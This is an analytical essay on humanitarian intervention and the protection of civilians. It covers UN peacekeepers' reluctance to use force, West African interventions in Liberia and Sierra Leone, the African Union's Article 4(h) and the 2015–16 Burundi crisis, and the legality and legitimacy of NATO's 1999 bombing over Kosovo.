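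The 80 per cent figure relies on what missions reported, and it includes many attacks that nobody could have stopped, because in most cases no peacekeeper was on the scene or reached it in time. The evidence on the use of force is more damaging because it concerns troops who were present. They evacuated people, sheltered them on bases or supported local soldiers, but almost never used force against the attackers except to defend themselves or UN property. Only four missions reported ever firing a warning shot, and only three reported ever firing to kill.

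The evaluators traced this partly to a second chain of command. A UN commander formally directs the battalions that governments lend, but officers told the evaluators that they routinely consulted their capitals about orders and followed the capital's advice even when it contradicted the commander's instructions. Some governments imposed written or unwritten "national caveats" that ruled out force altogether. Missions kept quiet about refusals to stay on good terms with the contingents. Individual soldiers also feared courts martial or prosecution if they used too much force, while one interviewee said there were no penalties for inaction.

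Several missions believed they were too weak and too thinly spread to fight. Many of their officers also did not understand that they had a duty to act when the host government could not or would not protect its people. Where government troops were killing civilians, using force against them risked losing the government's consent, on which the mission depended.

The UN's peacekeeping departments objected that the evaluators had defined force too narrowly, leaving out escorts, evacuations and the securing of areas, and had put too much emphasis on a last resort. This is partly fair, since an escort can save as many lives as a firefight. The departments also insisted that problems of command were "exceedingly rare". That reply is weaker, because the evaluators knew of no case in which a mission had told headquarters of a contingent's refusal, so headquarters was in a poor position to know how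 rare refusals were.

### Permission, means and will

A Security Council resolution can give a mission permission to act, but little else. In January 1994 Dallaire lacked permission, at least as UN headquarters read his mandate, and the Council could have granted it if anyone had asked. By June the mission lacked soldiers, and another resolution would not have produced them. In late 2012 the M23, a rebel group in eastern Congo, took the city of Goma while UN troops with a mandate to protect civilians were there. The UN's leaders argued that they could only support the Congolese army, which had fled. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services noted that they did not invoke their general authority to protect civilians.

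Goma shows how easily a force that is unwilling to act can claim that it lacks authority. A mission's weakness is also partly a choice, because the governments that say it is too small are often the ones that decided its size. One way to distinguish an unwilling force from one that lacks authority or troops is to check whether those in charge tried to get them, as Dallaire repeatedly did.

The evaluators did find one case in which new wording seemed to change behaviour. In 2013 the Council authorized a special brigade in Congo to carry out "targeted offensive operations", the mission threatened the M23 with force, and the rebels surrendered that year. The evaluators concluded that a clear mandate is the biggest factor in a mission's readiness to use force. But the resolution also brought in new troops from governments that had agreed to fight, so it is unclear how much of the change came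 from the new permission and how much from those governments' willingness. A precise mandate does at least make the excuse given at Goma harder to use.

### Do peacekeepers reduce killing?

An evaluation of attacks that took place will miss those that peacekeepers prevented. The oversight office itself called the deterrent value of their presence "unquantifiable but enormous". It based this judgment on interviews and on cases such as South Sudan, where unprecedented numbers of people found safety on UN bases.

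In *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (2013), Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon compared the number of peacekeepers deployed each month with the number of civilians killed in African civil wars after the Cold War. Higher numbers of troops and police were associated with fewer killings. Higher numbers of unarmed observers were not, which suggests that peacekeepers' capacity to act matters as well as their presence as witnesses.

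Such studies can mislead because the UN chooses where to send peacekeepers. If it sent large missions mainly to wars that were already calming down, the missions would look effective even if they did nothing. Research on where peacekeepers go mostly finds that they are sent to harder conflicts, which would make such studies understate the benefit. But troops may also arrive just after violence has peaked, when it would have fallen anyway. Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek addressed this problem in *The Promise of Peacekeeping* (2020) by using the rotation of African states through the Security Council's elected seats. A state with a seat can steer peacekeepers towards the conflicts it cares about, and the timing of its turn has little to do with how those wars are going. Like the other studies, the paper found that peacekeepers protect civilians. The method assumes that a seat affects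 the killing only through peacekeepers, which is open to doubt because a Council member can also press for sanctions or mediation.

These results are compatible with the oversight office's findings, because armed men may avoid a town with a UN battalion in it even if the battalion would not have defended it. Hanne Fjelde, Hultman and Desirée Nilsson found in *Protection Through Presence* (2019) that local deployments restrained rebel violence against civilians but had much less effect on government forces, which know how much the mission depends on their consent.

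This kind of deterrence depends on having enough troops and police. Late in 2025 the UN ordered deep cuts in both across its missions because members, above all the United States, had not paid what they owed. If the statistical studies are right, civilians will die as a result, even where the departing battalions had hardly ever fired.

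## West African forces in Liberia and Sierra Leone: authority from a regional body

The forces that failed in Rwanda and Srebrenica had the Security Council's authorization. In 1990, West African governments sent troops to Liberia without it, relying on their own regional organization. The UN Charter encourages regional bodies to settle local disputes peacefully. Under Article 53, in the United Nations' *Chapter VIII*, the Council can use these bodies for enforcement "under its authority", but they may not take enforcement action without its authorization. The full text, which Global Policy Forum reproduces, makes an exception only for measures against enemy states of the Second World War, and that exception is now obsolete. The article does not define enforcement, and lawyers usually exclude peacekeeping that the host government has accepted. It also does not specify that authorization must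 come before the operation.

### Liberia

In December 1989 Charles Taylor's National Patriotic Front of Liberia (NPFL) invaded from Ivory Coast to overthrow President Samuel Doe. Doe's army, dominated by his own Krahn people, killed Gio and Mano civilians, while Taylor's fighters killed Krahn and Mandingo. At the end of July 1990 soldiers massacred about 600 people sheltering in a church in Monrovia, the capital. Human Rights Watch's *Waging War to Keep the Peace* (1993) described the country as "without any prospect for intervention by the United States or the United Nations".

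In August the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent about 3,000 troops, known as ECOMOG, to impose a ceasefire and prepare elections within a year. The governments involved argued that the war was no longer internal, because it had trapped thousands of their nationals and driven tens of thousands of refugees into neighbouring countries. Their legal basis was weak. ECOWAS was an economic organization, and its members had never set up the institutions required by its 1981 defence protocol. A mediation committee of five governments made the decision instead of the full summit. Doe had asked for a force in July, when he controlled little beyond part of Monrovia. If his request counted as consent, ECOMOG could call itself a peacekeeping force and do without authorization. That description soon became inaccurate, because ECOMOG had to fight to push the NPFL out of the capital.

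Human Rights Watch criticizes much of what ECOMOG did later, but credits it with ending the slaughter of Krahn and Mandingo in Monrovia. Observers believed at least 10,000 Krahn were living there, many of them in disguise. Relief agencies were able to return. In September, however, a rival rebel leader's men seized Doe at ECOMOG's own headquarters and tortured him to death. ECOMOG's protection also did not extend far beyond the capital, since the NPFL held about 90 per cent of the country during the two-year truce that followed.

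Taylor attacked Monrovia again in October 1992. ECOMOG was short of men and accepted help from what remained of Doe's army, which had carried out the church massacre, and from ULIMO, a faction that soldiers from the same army had formed. Both looted. Human Rights Watch also heard many reports of looting by ECOMOG's own soldiers, though it found no systematic abuse in the territory they controlled. The air raids on Taylor's territory were worse. On 16 November ECOMOG bombed a charity's relief warehouse that had the charity's initials painted on its roof, and the following March aircraft strafed a food truck with 75 to 100 civilians near it. ECOMOG's commander denied that his pilots aimed at civilians. Nobody has a reliable count of the dead because independent observers could not reach the sites, but relief groups working there gave similar accounts. There was no sign that ECOMOG had investigated.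 In 1994 Human Rights Watch called for an inquiry into charges that Nigerian soldiers were collaborating with an armed faction in the south-east.

The force grew to more than 10,000 soldiers, the vast majority of them Nigerian. Gambia and Mali sent ten soldiers each, according to Singh (2022). Nigeria's military ruler, Ibrahim Babangida, was an ally of Doe, and some observers suspected him of trying to save Doe or to make Nigeria the regional superpower. Other participating states had reason to fear Taylor, because dissidents from Gambia, Ghana and Sierra Leone were working with the NPFL.

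ECOWAS was split, largely between its French-speaking and English-speaking members. Ivory Coast supported Taylor through much of the war. Burkina Faso, which also backed him, denied that the five-member committee had any authority to send troops. Taylor exploited the split by presenting ECOMOG as a Nigerian occupation. Senegal, a French-speaking country, joined the force in 1991, partly to appease him, but in May 1992 his fighters captured and executed six Senegalese soldiers. Early in 1993, Senegal withdrew its troops, whom Liberians considered the most courteous in the force.

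### Sierra Leone

In May 1997 soldiers in Sierra Leone overthrew Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, who had won an election the year before. They shared power with the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel movement notorious for mutilating civilians. Kabbah fled to Guinea and asked for help. In October the Security Council imposed an arms and oil embargo on the junta and authorized ECOWAS to enforce it by stopping ships. It did not authorize anyone to remove the junta. Nigerian-led ECOMOG troops removed it in February 1998, saying that its forces had attacked them first, and Kabbah returned in March. Nigeria was itself a military dictatorship at the time, under Sani Abacha.

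The rebels fought their way back into Freetown in January 1999, killing thousands of people and hacking off the hands of others. ECOMOG drove them out but lost many soldiers. UN observers and journalists reported that some ECOMOG troops summarily executed suspected rebels.

Kabbah's consent was a stronger legal basis for intervention than Doe's, since he had won an election and most governments still recognized him. If the consent of a president in exile is valid, the 1998 operation was military assistance to a government, and neither Article 53 nor the definition of humanitarian intervention applies to it. But Kabbah did not control the country, and a powerful neighbour could easily abuse a rule that lets exiles invite troops.

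### Approval after the fact

The UN Security Council never condemned either operation. In a Council debate in November 1992, Benin, speaking for ECOWAS, thanked the Council for its constant support and cited statements going back to January 1991. That day, in *Security Council resolution 788* (1992), the Council asked all states to respect ECOWAS's measures in Liberia, imposed an arms embargo, and condemned the attacks on ECOMOG by one of the warring parties, evidently Taylor's. All fifteen members voted in favour, according to the Council's voting record. In 1998 the Council welcomed the end of the junta in Sierra Leone.

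Some lawyers treat such texts as retrospective endorsement by the competent body and argue that this satisfies Article 53. The article's wording allows this argument. But commending a force is different from authorizing it, and the Council did not declare the 1990 landing lawful. By November 1992 ECOMOG had been in Monrovia for over two years and was the main obstacle between Taylor's fighters and the people of the city. Members who disliked how it had arrived still had good reason to support it, and they did so despite the bombing of the relief warehouse three days before the vote.

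Approval after the fact lets the Council judge what an intervener did instead of guessing what it will do. By January 1991 it was clear that the killing in Monrovia had stopped. But the delay also changes the effect of the veto. A permanent member that could have blocked permission before an operation can block condemnation afterwards, so an intervener with that member's support risks little by acting first. The Council's silence is therefore almost no evidence of whether an intervention was justified. Its unanimous support for ECOMOG is stronger evidence, since any permanent member could have blocked that support. The commission that proposed the Responsibility to Protect in 2001 cited both West African cases when it saw some leeway for approval after the fact in future. But if regional bodies come to count on such approval, they will have less reason to ask beforehand.

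### Consent in advance: Article 4(h)

African governments have since tried to settle who can authorize an intervention before a crisis begins. Article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act of 2000, the founding treaty of the African Union (AU), gives the AU a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state makes the decision, which needs a two-thirds majority according to *The African Union and coercive diplomacy* (Wilén and Williams, 2018). Article 4(g) forbids any single member to interfere in another's affairs, so the treaty gives Nigeria, for example, no right to act alone.

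Each state consents to military intervention when it joins the regional body, before it knows whether it will send troops or receive them. Yugoslavia was not a member of NATO and had given no such consent when NATO bombed it over Kosovo in 1999.

Scholars disagree about whether advance consent makes force lawful. A government may invite foreign troops, so perhaps it may also invite them years ahead. But it can withdraw an ordinary invitation, and Article 4(h) matters only when a government refuses intervention. Supporters can reply that a promise to accept rescue is worthless if the government can revoke it once it starts killing. This is a persuasive moral argument, but Article 103 of the UN Charter places members' Charter obligations above those in any other treaty. Wilén and Williams conclude that the AU would still need a Security Council resolution to comply with existing law. Afronomicslaw's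 *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (2022) reports that the debate remains unresolved. Maluwa considers Article 4(h) the most important recent African contribution to international law, while Corten and Koutroulis think that many of its proponents read too much into it.

Before 2015 the AU had invoked the clause only to support the trial of Hissène Habré, Chad's former president. The AU declined to use it over Darfur and Libya, although it recognized that crimes covered by the clause were taking place in both.

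### Burundi, 2015 to 2016

The AU first threatened a government with force under Article 4(h) in Burundi, where President Pierre Nkurunziza had provoked protests, and then a failed coup, by running for a third term. Wilén and Williams cite estimates of 1,155 violent deaths between April 2015 and April 2016, about 60 per cent of them civilians. On 11 December 2015 gunmen attacked three military posts in Bujumbura, the largest city. Security forces reportedly rounded up and executed suspects, and the government admitted to 87 deaths.

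Six days later, the African Union's Peace and Security Council, which is responsible for crises, authorized a force of up to 5,000 to protect civilians and gave Burundi 96 hours to accept it, according to its *Communiqué* (2015). If Burundi refused, the AU council would recommend that the Assembly apply Article 4(h). The AU council also asked the UN Security Council for a Chapter VII resolution, which suggests that it did not want to rely on Article 4(h) alone. UN News' *UN Security Council calls for stepped up mediation efforts in conflict-torn Burundi* (2015) reports that the Security Council responded with a statement urging Burundians to cooperate with the proposed mission.

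The AU undercut its own threat before the deadline had passed. On 19 December Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, head of the AU Commission (the Union's secretariat), wrote to the UN that planning for the force assumed Burundi's consent. Ban (2015) forwarded her letter to the Security Council in *Letter dated 24 December 2015 from the Secretary-General*.

Burundi's parliament rejected the force unanimously, and Nkurunziza promised that Burundians would fight it. In documents its ambassador sent to the UN, the government argued that the AU had relied on manipulated reports and that Burundi had no warring parties for troops to separate (Shingiro, 2016, *Letter dated 4 February 2016 from the Permanent Representative of Burundi*). Amnesty International had published satellite images of what it considered probable mass graves. The government replied that the images showed only disturbed earth in farming country.

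When the Peace and Security Council met again on 29 January 2016, at the level of heads of state, no member argued strongly for the force, according to Dersso's (2016) inside account. Tanzania's foreign minister pointed out that violence and refugee flows had fallen since December, and warned that sending troops would wreck the peace talks and cause panic. Yahya Jammeh, Gambia's president, called the matter internal to Burundi and promised to fight a forced deployment "tooth and nail". The members decided not to deploy because it would be "premature" (African Union Peace and Security Council, *Communiqué*, 2016). The AU's commissioner for peace and security then confirmed that no troops would go without Burundi's consent (Foltyn, *No AU troops for Burundi*, 2016).

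Many commentators saw this as rulers protecting one another. Dersso thinks that flaws in procedure and genuine doubts about the evidence also played a part. He notes that 38 member states had just voted to re-elect Burundi to the Peace and Security Council, a possible sign of doubt. That is weak evidence, because Burundi was Central Africa's uncontested choice for the seat. Wilén and Williams emphasize autocrats' fear of a precedent and Burundi's skilful diplomacy more. Burundi had some 5,000 soldiers in the AU's mission in Somalia, which made other governments reluctant to confront it. The International Crisis Group, in *The African Union and the Burundi Crisis* (2016), describes a wide rift between the member states and the Commission, which had pushed for the December decision.

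The doubts about the evidence look weak in hindsight. In 2017 a UN commission of inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that Burundian forces had been committing crimes against humanity since April 2015, which would meet the threshold in Article 4(h). But the civil war and genocide that many feared did not follow, and 5,000 soldiers fighting their way into Bujumbura might well have killed more people than they saved. The AU probably could not have found that many soldiers either. Its most likely source of troops, the East African standby force, included a battalion pledged by Burundi. Rwanda had pledged another, but the AU could not have sent Rwandan soldiers because Burundi accused Rwanda of training rebels.

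### Coups and a lost election

Jammeh lost Gambia's presidential election in December 2016 and refused to leave office. In January 2017, a year after he had promised to resist a forced deployment to Burundi, ECOWAS troops entered Gambia with the AU's endorsement and at the request of the winner, Adama Barrow. Jammeh went into exile. The Security Council had expressed support for ECOWAS's efforts but had not authorized force. Wilén and Williams distinguish this case from Burundi because its purpose was to uphold an election result. They group it with the AU's 2008 operation in the Comoros, which removed an island's ruler after an illegal election.

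ECOWAS made a similar threat in Niger in July 2023, after the presidential guard had detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. It gave the officers a week to restore him but sent no troops when the deadline passed. The military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso had warned that they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war, and many politicians in northern Nigeria opposed fighting a neighbour. In Benin in December 2025, by contrast, the government was still in office when soldiers announced a coup. It asked for help, and Nigerian aircraft and troops helped defeat the attempt.

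Benin's request is the clearest case of consent. Barrow had a good claim to speak for Gambia but did not yet control it, and in Niger the officers who held power would have resisted any intervening force. None of the three crises involved mass atrocities. African regional bodies have evidently found it easier to agree on using force to restore or protect presidents than to protect people from their own presidents. This is unsurprising because presidents make these decisions. Voting to reverse a coup makes a president's own position safer, while voting to apply Article 4(h) creates a precedent that others may use against him.

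### Are neighbours better placed to authorize?

Neighbours often know more about a crisis than distant governments do. The AU had human rights observers in Bujumbura, and an African fact-finding team was in Burundi during the killings of December 2015. Their information reached the Commission's officials, who could not authorize an intervention, but it did not persuade the governments that could. One ambassador reportedly complained that the danger had been exaggerated.

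Neighbours also have more at stake, which made West African governments willing to send soldiers to Liberia when nobody else would. But a stake can also be a reason not to intervene. Tanzania took in more of the new Burundian refugees than any other country, and it opposed the force partly because it expected fighting to drive out more people. Neighbours with a stake may also disagree, as Ivory Coast and Nigeria did when they supported opposite sides in Liberia.

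Advance consent is the best argument for regional authorization, because it answers the complaint that outsiders are imposing their own rules. It gave the AU a claim on Burundi that no outside power had, but the AU still depended on its members and the UN for soldiers and money. ECOWAS could act in Liberia and Sierra Leone because Nigeria was willing to provide most of the troops, which also gave Nigeria the most influence over how the force behaved. A regional body without such a member may be more impartial, but it will struggle to carry out a rescue it has authorized.

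## NATO in Kosovo, 1999: "illegal but legitimate"

NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's permission. The Council neither commended nor condemned the bombing, although it had commended ECOWAS's intervention in Liberia after troops were sent there without its permission. Most international lawyers think the NATO bombing was illegal, but some of them think it was still right.

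### From repression to bombing

Kosovo was a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, which with Montenegro made up what was left of Yugoslavia. In 1989 Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's leader, revoked its autonomy, and for most of the following decade Albanians resisted without violence. *The Kosovo Report* (2000), by the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, describes how this changed after the 1995 peace talks on Bosnia left Kosovo out and many Albanians concluded that only violence would get the world's attention. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), then a small guerrilla group, attacked Serbian police in the hope of drawing in outside powers. Serbian forces struck back at civilians as well as guerrillas, and after they massacred 58 people in the village of Prekaz early in 1998, the fighting spread.

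The commission estimates that around 1,000 civilians had been killed by September 1998, but calls the evidence uncertain. It had one count of 300 deaths up to May and another of 750 from May to August, and neither separated civilians from KLA fighters. The evidence on displacement is clearer, with more than 400,000 people forced to leave their homes between February 1998 and March 1999.

In resolution 1199 of September 1998, the Council found a threat to peace in the region and demanded that Yugoslavia withdraw the forces it was using against civilians. It did not authorize force. NATO threatened air strikes anyway, and in October Milošević agreed to pull troops back and admit 2,000 unarmed monitors. Violence fell, and many displaced people went home. But the KLA moved into the positions the troops had left, and by the end of December the Yugoslav army was firing on villages again. On 15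 January 1999 Yugoslav forces killed 45 Albanians at Račak.

The United States, Russia and four European powers then summoned both sides to Rambouillet, in France. Their plan would have restored Kosovo's autonomy, disarmed the KLA, brought in 30,000 NATO troops and put off the question of independence for three years. An annex that appeared late in the talks would have let those troops move freely throughout Yugoslavia. The Albanian delegation signed on 18 March, but the Yugoslav delegation refused. The monitors left, and NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March.

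NATO's governments expected Milošević to give in within days, and had said publicly that they would not send ground troops to fight. He held out for 78 days. The aircraft flew above 15,000 feet to stay clear of Yugoslav air defences, and by several accounts they did little damage to the army in Kosovo. From late April NATO also bombed bridges, factories, power stations and broadcasters across Serbia. In early June Milošević accepted a peace plan that EU and Russian envoys had brought to Belgrade. On 10 June NATO stopped bombing, and the Council adopted resolution 1244, which put Kosovo under UN administration and a NATO-led force while reaffirming Yugoslavia's territorial integrity.

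### What governments claimed, and what the Council did

NATO never settled on a legal argument. *The Kosovo Crisis*, by Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, reviews its members' statements and finds that only Belgium and Britain clearly claimed a right of humanitarian intervention, though the Netherlands came close. France relied on the Security Council's earlier resolutions. Months before the bombing, Germany's foreign minister warned that NATO's decision "must not become a precedent". Belgium told the International Court of Justice that there was "no shortage of precedents" and listed the Indian, Vietnamese and Tanzanian invasions of the 1970s, along with Liberia and Sierra Leone. None of those interveners had based its case on such a right, so the list supports Belgium's claim less than it appears to. The Court never ruled on the bombing because it found it had no jurisdiction over the ten cases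 Yugoslavia brought against NATO members.

Russia told the Council on the first night that the bombing violated the Charter and would itself have "truly devastating humanitarian consequences". China also condemned the attack. It had abstained on a resolution the previous October and stressed after the vote that the resolution did not authorize force. India spoke of "unprovoked military aggression". The Non-Aligned Movement, which then had 114 members, called in April for an immediate end to all hostilities and a return to diplomacy under the UN. In September the Group of 77, an alliance of 132 developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention.

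On 26 March the Council voted on a draft by Russia, Belarus and India that called the bombing a "flagrant violation" of the ban on force. It lost by twelve votes to three. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos treat the vote as having no legal effect, because a Council that fails to condemn something has decided nothing. That must be right, since an American, British or French veto would have killed the draft in any case. The vote is more useful as evidence of opinion. NATO had only five members on the Council, so seven of the twelve votes came from outside the alliance. But a government could vote against the draft without approving of the bombing. Argentina and Gabon voted against it even though both had criticized the attack two days earlier. Other governments complained that the draft ignored what Yugoslavia had done.

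Lawyers have also looked for approval of the bombing in resolution 1244. Alain Pellet thinks the Council would not have built an administration on the results of the bombing if it had considered the bombing a crime. But Bruno Simma pointed out in 1999 that the Council often has to work with situations that began illegally. Simma's view fits the text better, because the resolution does not commend NATO, whereas the Council had commended ECOWAS by name over Liberia.

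### The dead, the displaced and the wartime claims

The commission estimated that about 10,000 people were killed between late March and mid-June 1999, the vast majority of them Albanians killed by Yugoslav forces. About 863,000 civilians fled abroad or were forced out, and another 590,000 were displaced inside Kosovo. Together they made up more than 90 per cent of the Albanian population.

The death toll is a statistical estimate, since investigators had exhumed only 2,788 bodies from mass graves when the commission reported. The commission's *Annexes* compare three studies. A team from the American Bar Association and the American Association for the Advancement of Science estimated that about 10,500 Albanians were killed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7,494 to 13,627. A household survey by the American Centers for Disease Control gave 12,000, with a much wider interval, and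 Physicians for Human Rights gave 9,269. The studies cover slightly different periods but agree on the order of magnitude.

NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians, and NATO lost nobody in combat. Human Rights Watch documented between 488 and 527 civilian deaths, and Yugoslavia's foreign ministry counted about 495, an unusually close agreement between a bombed government and an outside investigator.

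The commission found that both NATO and Belgrade exaggerated during the war. In May the American defence secretary, William Cohen, suggested that Serb forces might have murdered missing Albanian men in numbers many times higher than any later estimate. A month earlier, Germany's defence minister, Rudolf Scharping, had announced the discovery of Operation Horseshoe, a secret Serbian plan to expel the Albanians. If the plan predated the bombing, NATO could say that the expulsions would have happened anyway. But Heinz Loquai, a retired brigadier general, concluded in March 2000 that the plan had been fabricated in Germany from routine Bulgarian intelligence reports. The British barrister Mark Littman relies on this finding in his case against the war (Littman, in *Kosovo*). The commission left open whether the plan was genuine.

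Even if the Horseshoe document was a fake, the expulsions were organized. Before March, two trains a day ran from Pristina to the Macedonian border, usually with three carriages each. During the expulsions, the authorities added three or four more a day, with 13 to 20 carriages. The AAAS compared when refugees left with when and where NATO attacked. It found that people left in three waves that matched neither the bombing nor the mass killings, and concluded that this looked like systematic expulsion rather than panic. The UN's war crimes tribunal in The Hague later convicted several senior Yugoslav and Serbian officials over the deportations.

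### Did the bombing cause the expulsions?

The commission concluded that NATO did not provoke the attacks on Albanian civilians, but that the bombing and the departure of the monitors made an expulsion on this scale feasible. Yugoslav forces could attack the people who had asked for NATO's help more easily than they could attack NATO's aircraft.

Littman argues that the bombing caused the expulsions. He says the earlier displacement was a reaction to KLA attacks, was a quarter or a fifth of the size, and was mostly temporary, since almost all the displaced villagers had gone home by the end of 1998. He also says Albanians were not driven out of Kosovo itself until the bombing began. That claim is hard to reconcile with figures from the UN's refugee agency, which counted 200,000 refugees outside Kosovo in August 1998, although people still dispute how many had been expelled and how many had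 fled the fighting. There were also signs of preparation before the war. In January 1999 the army sealed off at least three areas, shelled people out of their villages and stopped them from leaving the area. There had been no KLA activity in one of these areas. Between January and mid-March the army drove at least another 150,000 people from their homes.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "provoke". The commission is plainly right to blame the soldiers and police who emptied the villages, and those who sent them. Whether the expulsions would have happened without the bombing is a separate question, and the commission admits that nobody can know. It also describes the expulsions as partly revenge on the Albanians, which comes close to conceding that the bombing set them off. The trains and the waves of refugees prove that the expulsions were organized, but not that they would have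 been ordered if NATO had not bombed. Yugoslavia would probably have gone on emptying parts of Kosovo in 1999, as it had in 1998, but it probably would not have displaced nine in ten Albanians within eleven weeks.

NATO's decision should be judged more by what it could foresee than by who was to blame. Littman quotes NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, who told the BBC in April that "we knew there were going to be some horrendous atrocities". The head of the CIA had reportedly warned of ethnic cleansing. Yet NATO had no troops in place to prevent it, would have needed months to prepare an invasion, and had made no plans for refugees. The commission calls the failure to foresee the attacks a serious mistake. If Clark's account is accurate, NATO did foresee them, at least in part, and went ahead with the bombing without protecting the people most at risk.

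Later accounts sometimes reverse the order of events. In *Between Peacekeeping and Peace Enforcement*, a study written on a NATO fellowship, Trzeciak (2003) says the alliance acted once it was clear that Yugoslavia was carrying out mass expulsions, and cites a NATO statement about hundreds of thousands of people driven from Kosovo. But NATO issued that statement on 12 April, nearly three weeks after the bombing began, and most of those people had left during those weeks.

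### The commission's verdict

Sweden's prime minister, Göran Persson, and Kofi Annan both supported the commission, which drew many of its members from outside the West. It found the intervention "illegal but legitimate". The intervention was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it beforehand, but the commission considered it justified on the grounds that all diplomatic avenues had been exhausted and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression under Serbian rule.

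The claim that diplomacy had been "exhausted" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. The commission found no evidence that NATO ever offered to bargain over who would command the troops in Kosovo or where they could go, although the American secretary of state had said that Yugoslavia could accept the political terms. It also concluded that the negotiations fell short of the legal duty to seek a peaceful settlement, and that NATO had not made a full effort at the UN. NATO never put a proposal to the Security Council, because it expected Russian and Chinese vetoes. It did not turn to the General Assembly either, where no veto applies but where it would probably have failed to win the required two-thirds majority. Littman stresses that in June NATO settled for a UN administration and no access to the rest of Yugoslavia, terms that it might have offered in February. The best answer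 is that Milošević accepted those terms only after eleven weeks of bombing, and that Belgrade's minimum demands could not be reconciled with the Albanians'. Even so, "exhausted" is too strong a word, because NATO left an obvious concession untried.

The other ground, liberation, rests on the war's result, though not the result NATO had promised. The commission says outright that NATO failed in its avowed aim of preventing massive ethnic cleansing, and concludes that the war "was neither a success nor a failure; it was in fact both". Yugoslav forces left, and more than 700,000 refugees returned within months. But about half of Kosovo's 200,000 Serbs fled or were forced out, many after NATO's soldiers had arrived. The Kosovo war, like Tanzania's invasion of Uganda, looks better or worse depending on when one assesses its results.

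NATO's motives were also mixed. Trzeciak cites a list by Adam Roberts that includes guilt over Bosnia, reluctance to take in refugees and the alliance's credibility. The commission says that the case for war did not rest on the scale of the suffering in early 1999, which was lower than in the previous summer. Governments wanted to prevent a repeat of 1998 and of Bosnia, and they felt obliged to carry out their threat to bomb.

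To guide future cases, the commission proposed eleven principles. Three are thresholds that any legitimate humanitarian intervention must meet:

1. There are severe and sustained violations of human rights or humanitarian law, or a state has collapsed and left its people in great suffering and danger.
2. The overriding aim, at every stage, is to protect the victims directly.
3. The method is reasonably calculated to end the catastrophe as fast as possible, while protecting all civilians and avoiding punishment of the target state.

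The other eight, which the commission calls contextual, raise or lower an intervention's legitimacy:

1. The interveners have made a serious attempt at a peaceful solution.
2. The lack of Council approval is not conclusive if a member has used its veto, or if the interveners reasonably expect a veto and cannot practically appeal to the General Assembly.
3. They have tried lesser measures, such as mediation, sanctions and observers, and further delay would make a catastrophe significantly more likely.
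4. Several states have authorized the action together and take part in it.
5. No principal organ of the UN has formally condemned it.
6. The interveners observe the laws of war even more strictly than usual.
7. They seek no territory or economic gain, and are willing to leave as early as they can.
8. They commit enough resources afterwards to rebuild the society, and do not impose prolonged punitive sanctions.

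The commission offered this framework to structure the debate over Kosovo, not to settle it. Its own evidence makes the third threshold a problem for its verdict. Bombing from 15,000 feet could not stop soldiers going from house to house, and NATO had no other option ready. A defender can reply that "reasonably calculated" refers to what NATO could expect in March, and that the threat of bombing had worked on Milošević the previous October. But the commission calls the belief in a short war "a major mistake". If that belief was unreasonable, the intervention failed a test the commission had made mandatory.

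The principle about UN condemnation asks little of an intervener with a permanent member on its side, let alone three.

### What to do with a justified breach

If NATO was right to break the law, one response is to change the law. Antonio Cassese, an Italian lawyer who had been the first president of the tribunal in The Hague, wrote in 1999 that the bombing was morally justified but illegal. He suggested that it might gradually lead to a customary rule allowing armed countermeasures solely to end atrocities amounting to crimes against humanity. A few months later he judged it premature to say that such a rule had emerged. The commission also wanted to close the gap between legality and legitimacy, but through the UN, with a General Assembly declaration followed, if possible, by Charter amendments. One of these would have added serious human rights violations to the grounds for Council action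 in Article 39.

The strongest objection to a written exception is that somebody must decide when its conditions are met. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos argue that letting each state decide for itself would restore an unregulated right to use force. If the Security Council decides, a permanent member can still use its veto, only at an earlier stage. Michael Byers and Simon Chesterman doubted that anyone would find workable criteria that satisfied "more than a handful of states". Participants at the commission's seminar in Johannesburg feared that a set of principles would only give great powers more discretion. The commission that followed in 2001 kept the Council at the centre and changed the question to one of responsibility.

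The doubts of Byers and Chesterman are a reason to leave the rule alone and tolerate a rare breach instead. Simma thought that "only a thin red line" separated NATO's action from legality. He thought a state might break the law openly as a last resort, for reasons as strong as those in Kosovo, but should never make this a policy. Thomas Franck compared this approach to mitigation in a criminal trial, where the court finds the defendant guilty but imposes a light or nominal penalty. The approach keeps the ban intact and puts the burden of explanation on the intervener.

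Vaughan Lowe warned that if NATO calls Kosovo a unique case that sets no precedent, other states will claim unique cases of their own, as Russia later did. Franck's comparison to a defendant who pleads mitigation also assumes a judge who can convict. The International Court of Justice had no jurisdiction over NATO's members, and three of them could veto any censure by the Security Council, so NATO faced no penalty that could be reduced. Defenders of toleration can answer that a written exception would not have produced a judge either, and that states will probably intervene less often if they must admit to breaking the law than if they can cite a clause. That seems right, but few NATO governments admitted to breaking the law. Most listed reasons for intervening and left it unclear whether they were claiming a legal right.

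Littman rejects the verdict that the bombing was illegal but legitimate. He was answering a British House of Commons committee, which had found it "of dubious legality" but morally justified, and his argument applies equally to the commission. He says the Charter's limits on force are solemn promises meant to save people from war, and it is not clear that breaking them can ever be moral. Even if it can, he argues, those who bomb a country of ten million people need clear and convincing proof of the facts that justify it. He thinks NATO lacked that proof. He argues that NATO attacked only the Serbs although the KLA had restarted the fighting, punished Yugoslavia for refusing terms that no state would have accepted, and left the Albanians worse off.

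Littman's demand for proof is hard to fault, and the episode of the Horseshoe plan supports it. His argument from the Charter is too broad, since it would also have kept Annan's imagined coalition out of Rwanda. The commission agrees that the KLA broke the truce, but found that abuses by Yugoslav forces far outstripped the KLA's. Whether the Albanians ended up worse off depends on the dates compared. They were much worse off in April 1999 than in February. By the following year most of those who survived were at home and free of Milošević's police, which no agreement on offer at Rambouillet would have reliably secured. This is the best reply to Littman, though it requires accepting the 10,000 deaths for the sake of a liberation that NATO had not announced as its aim.

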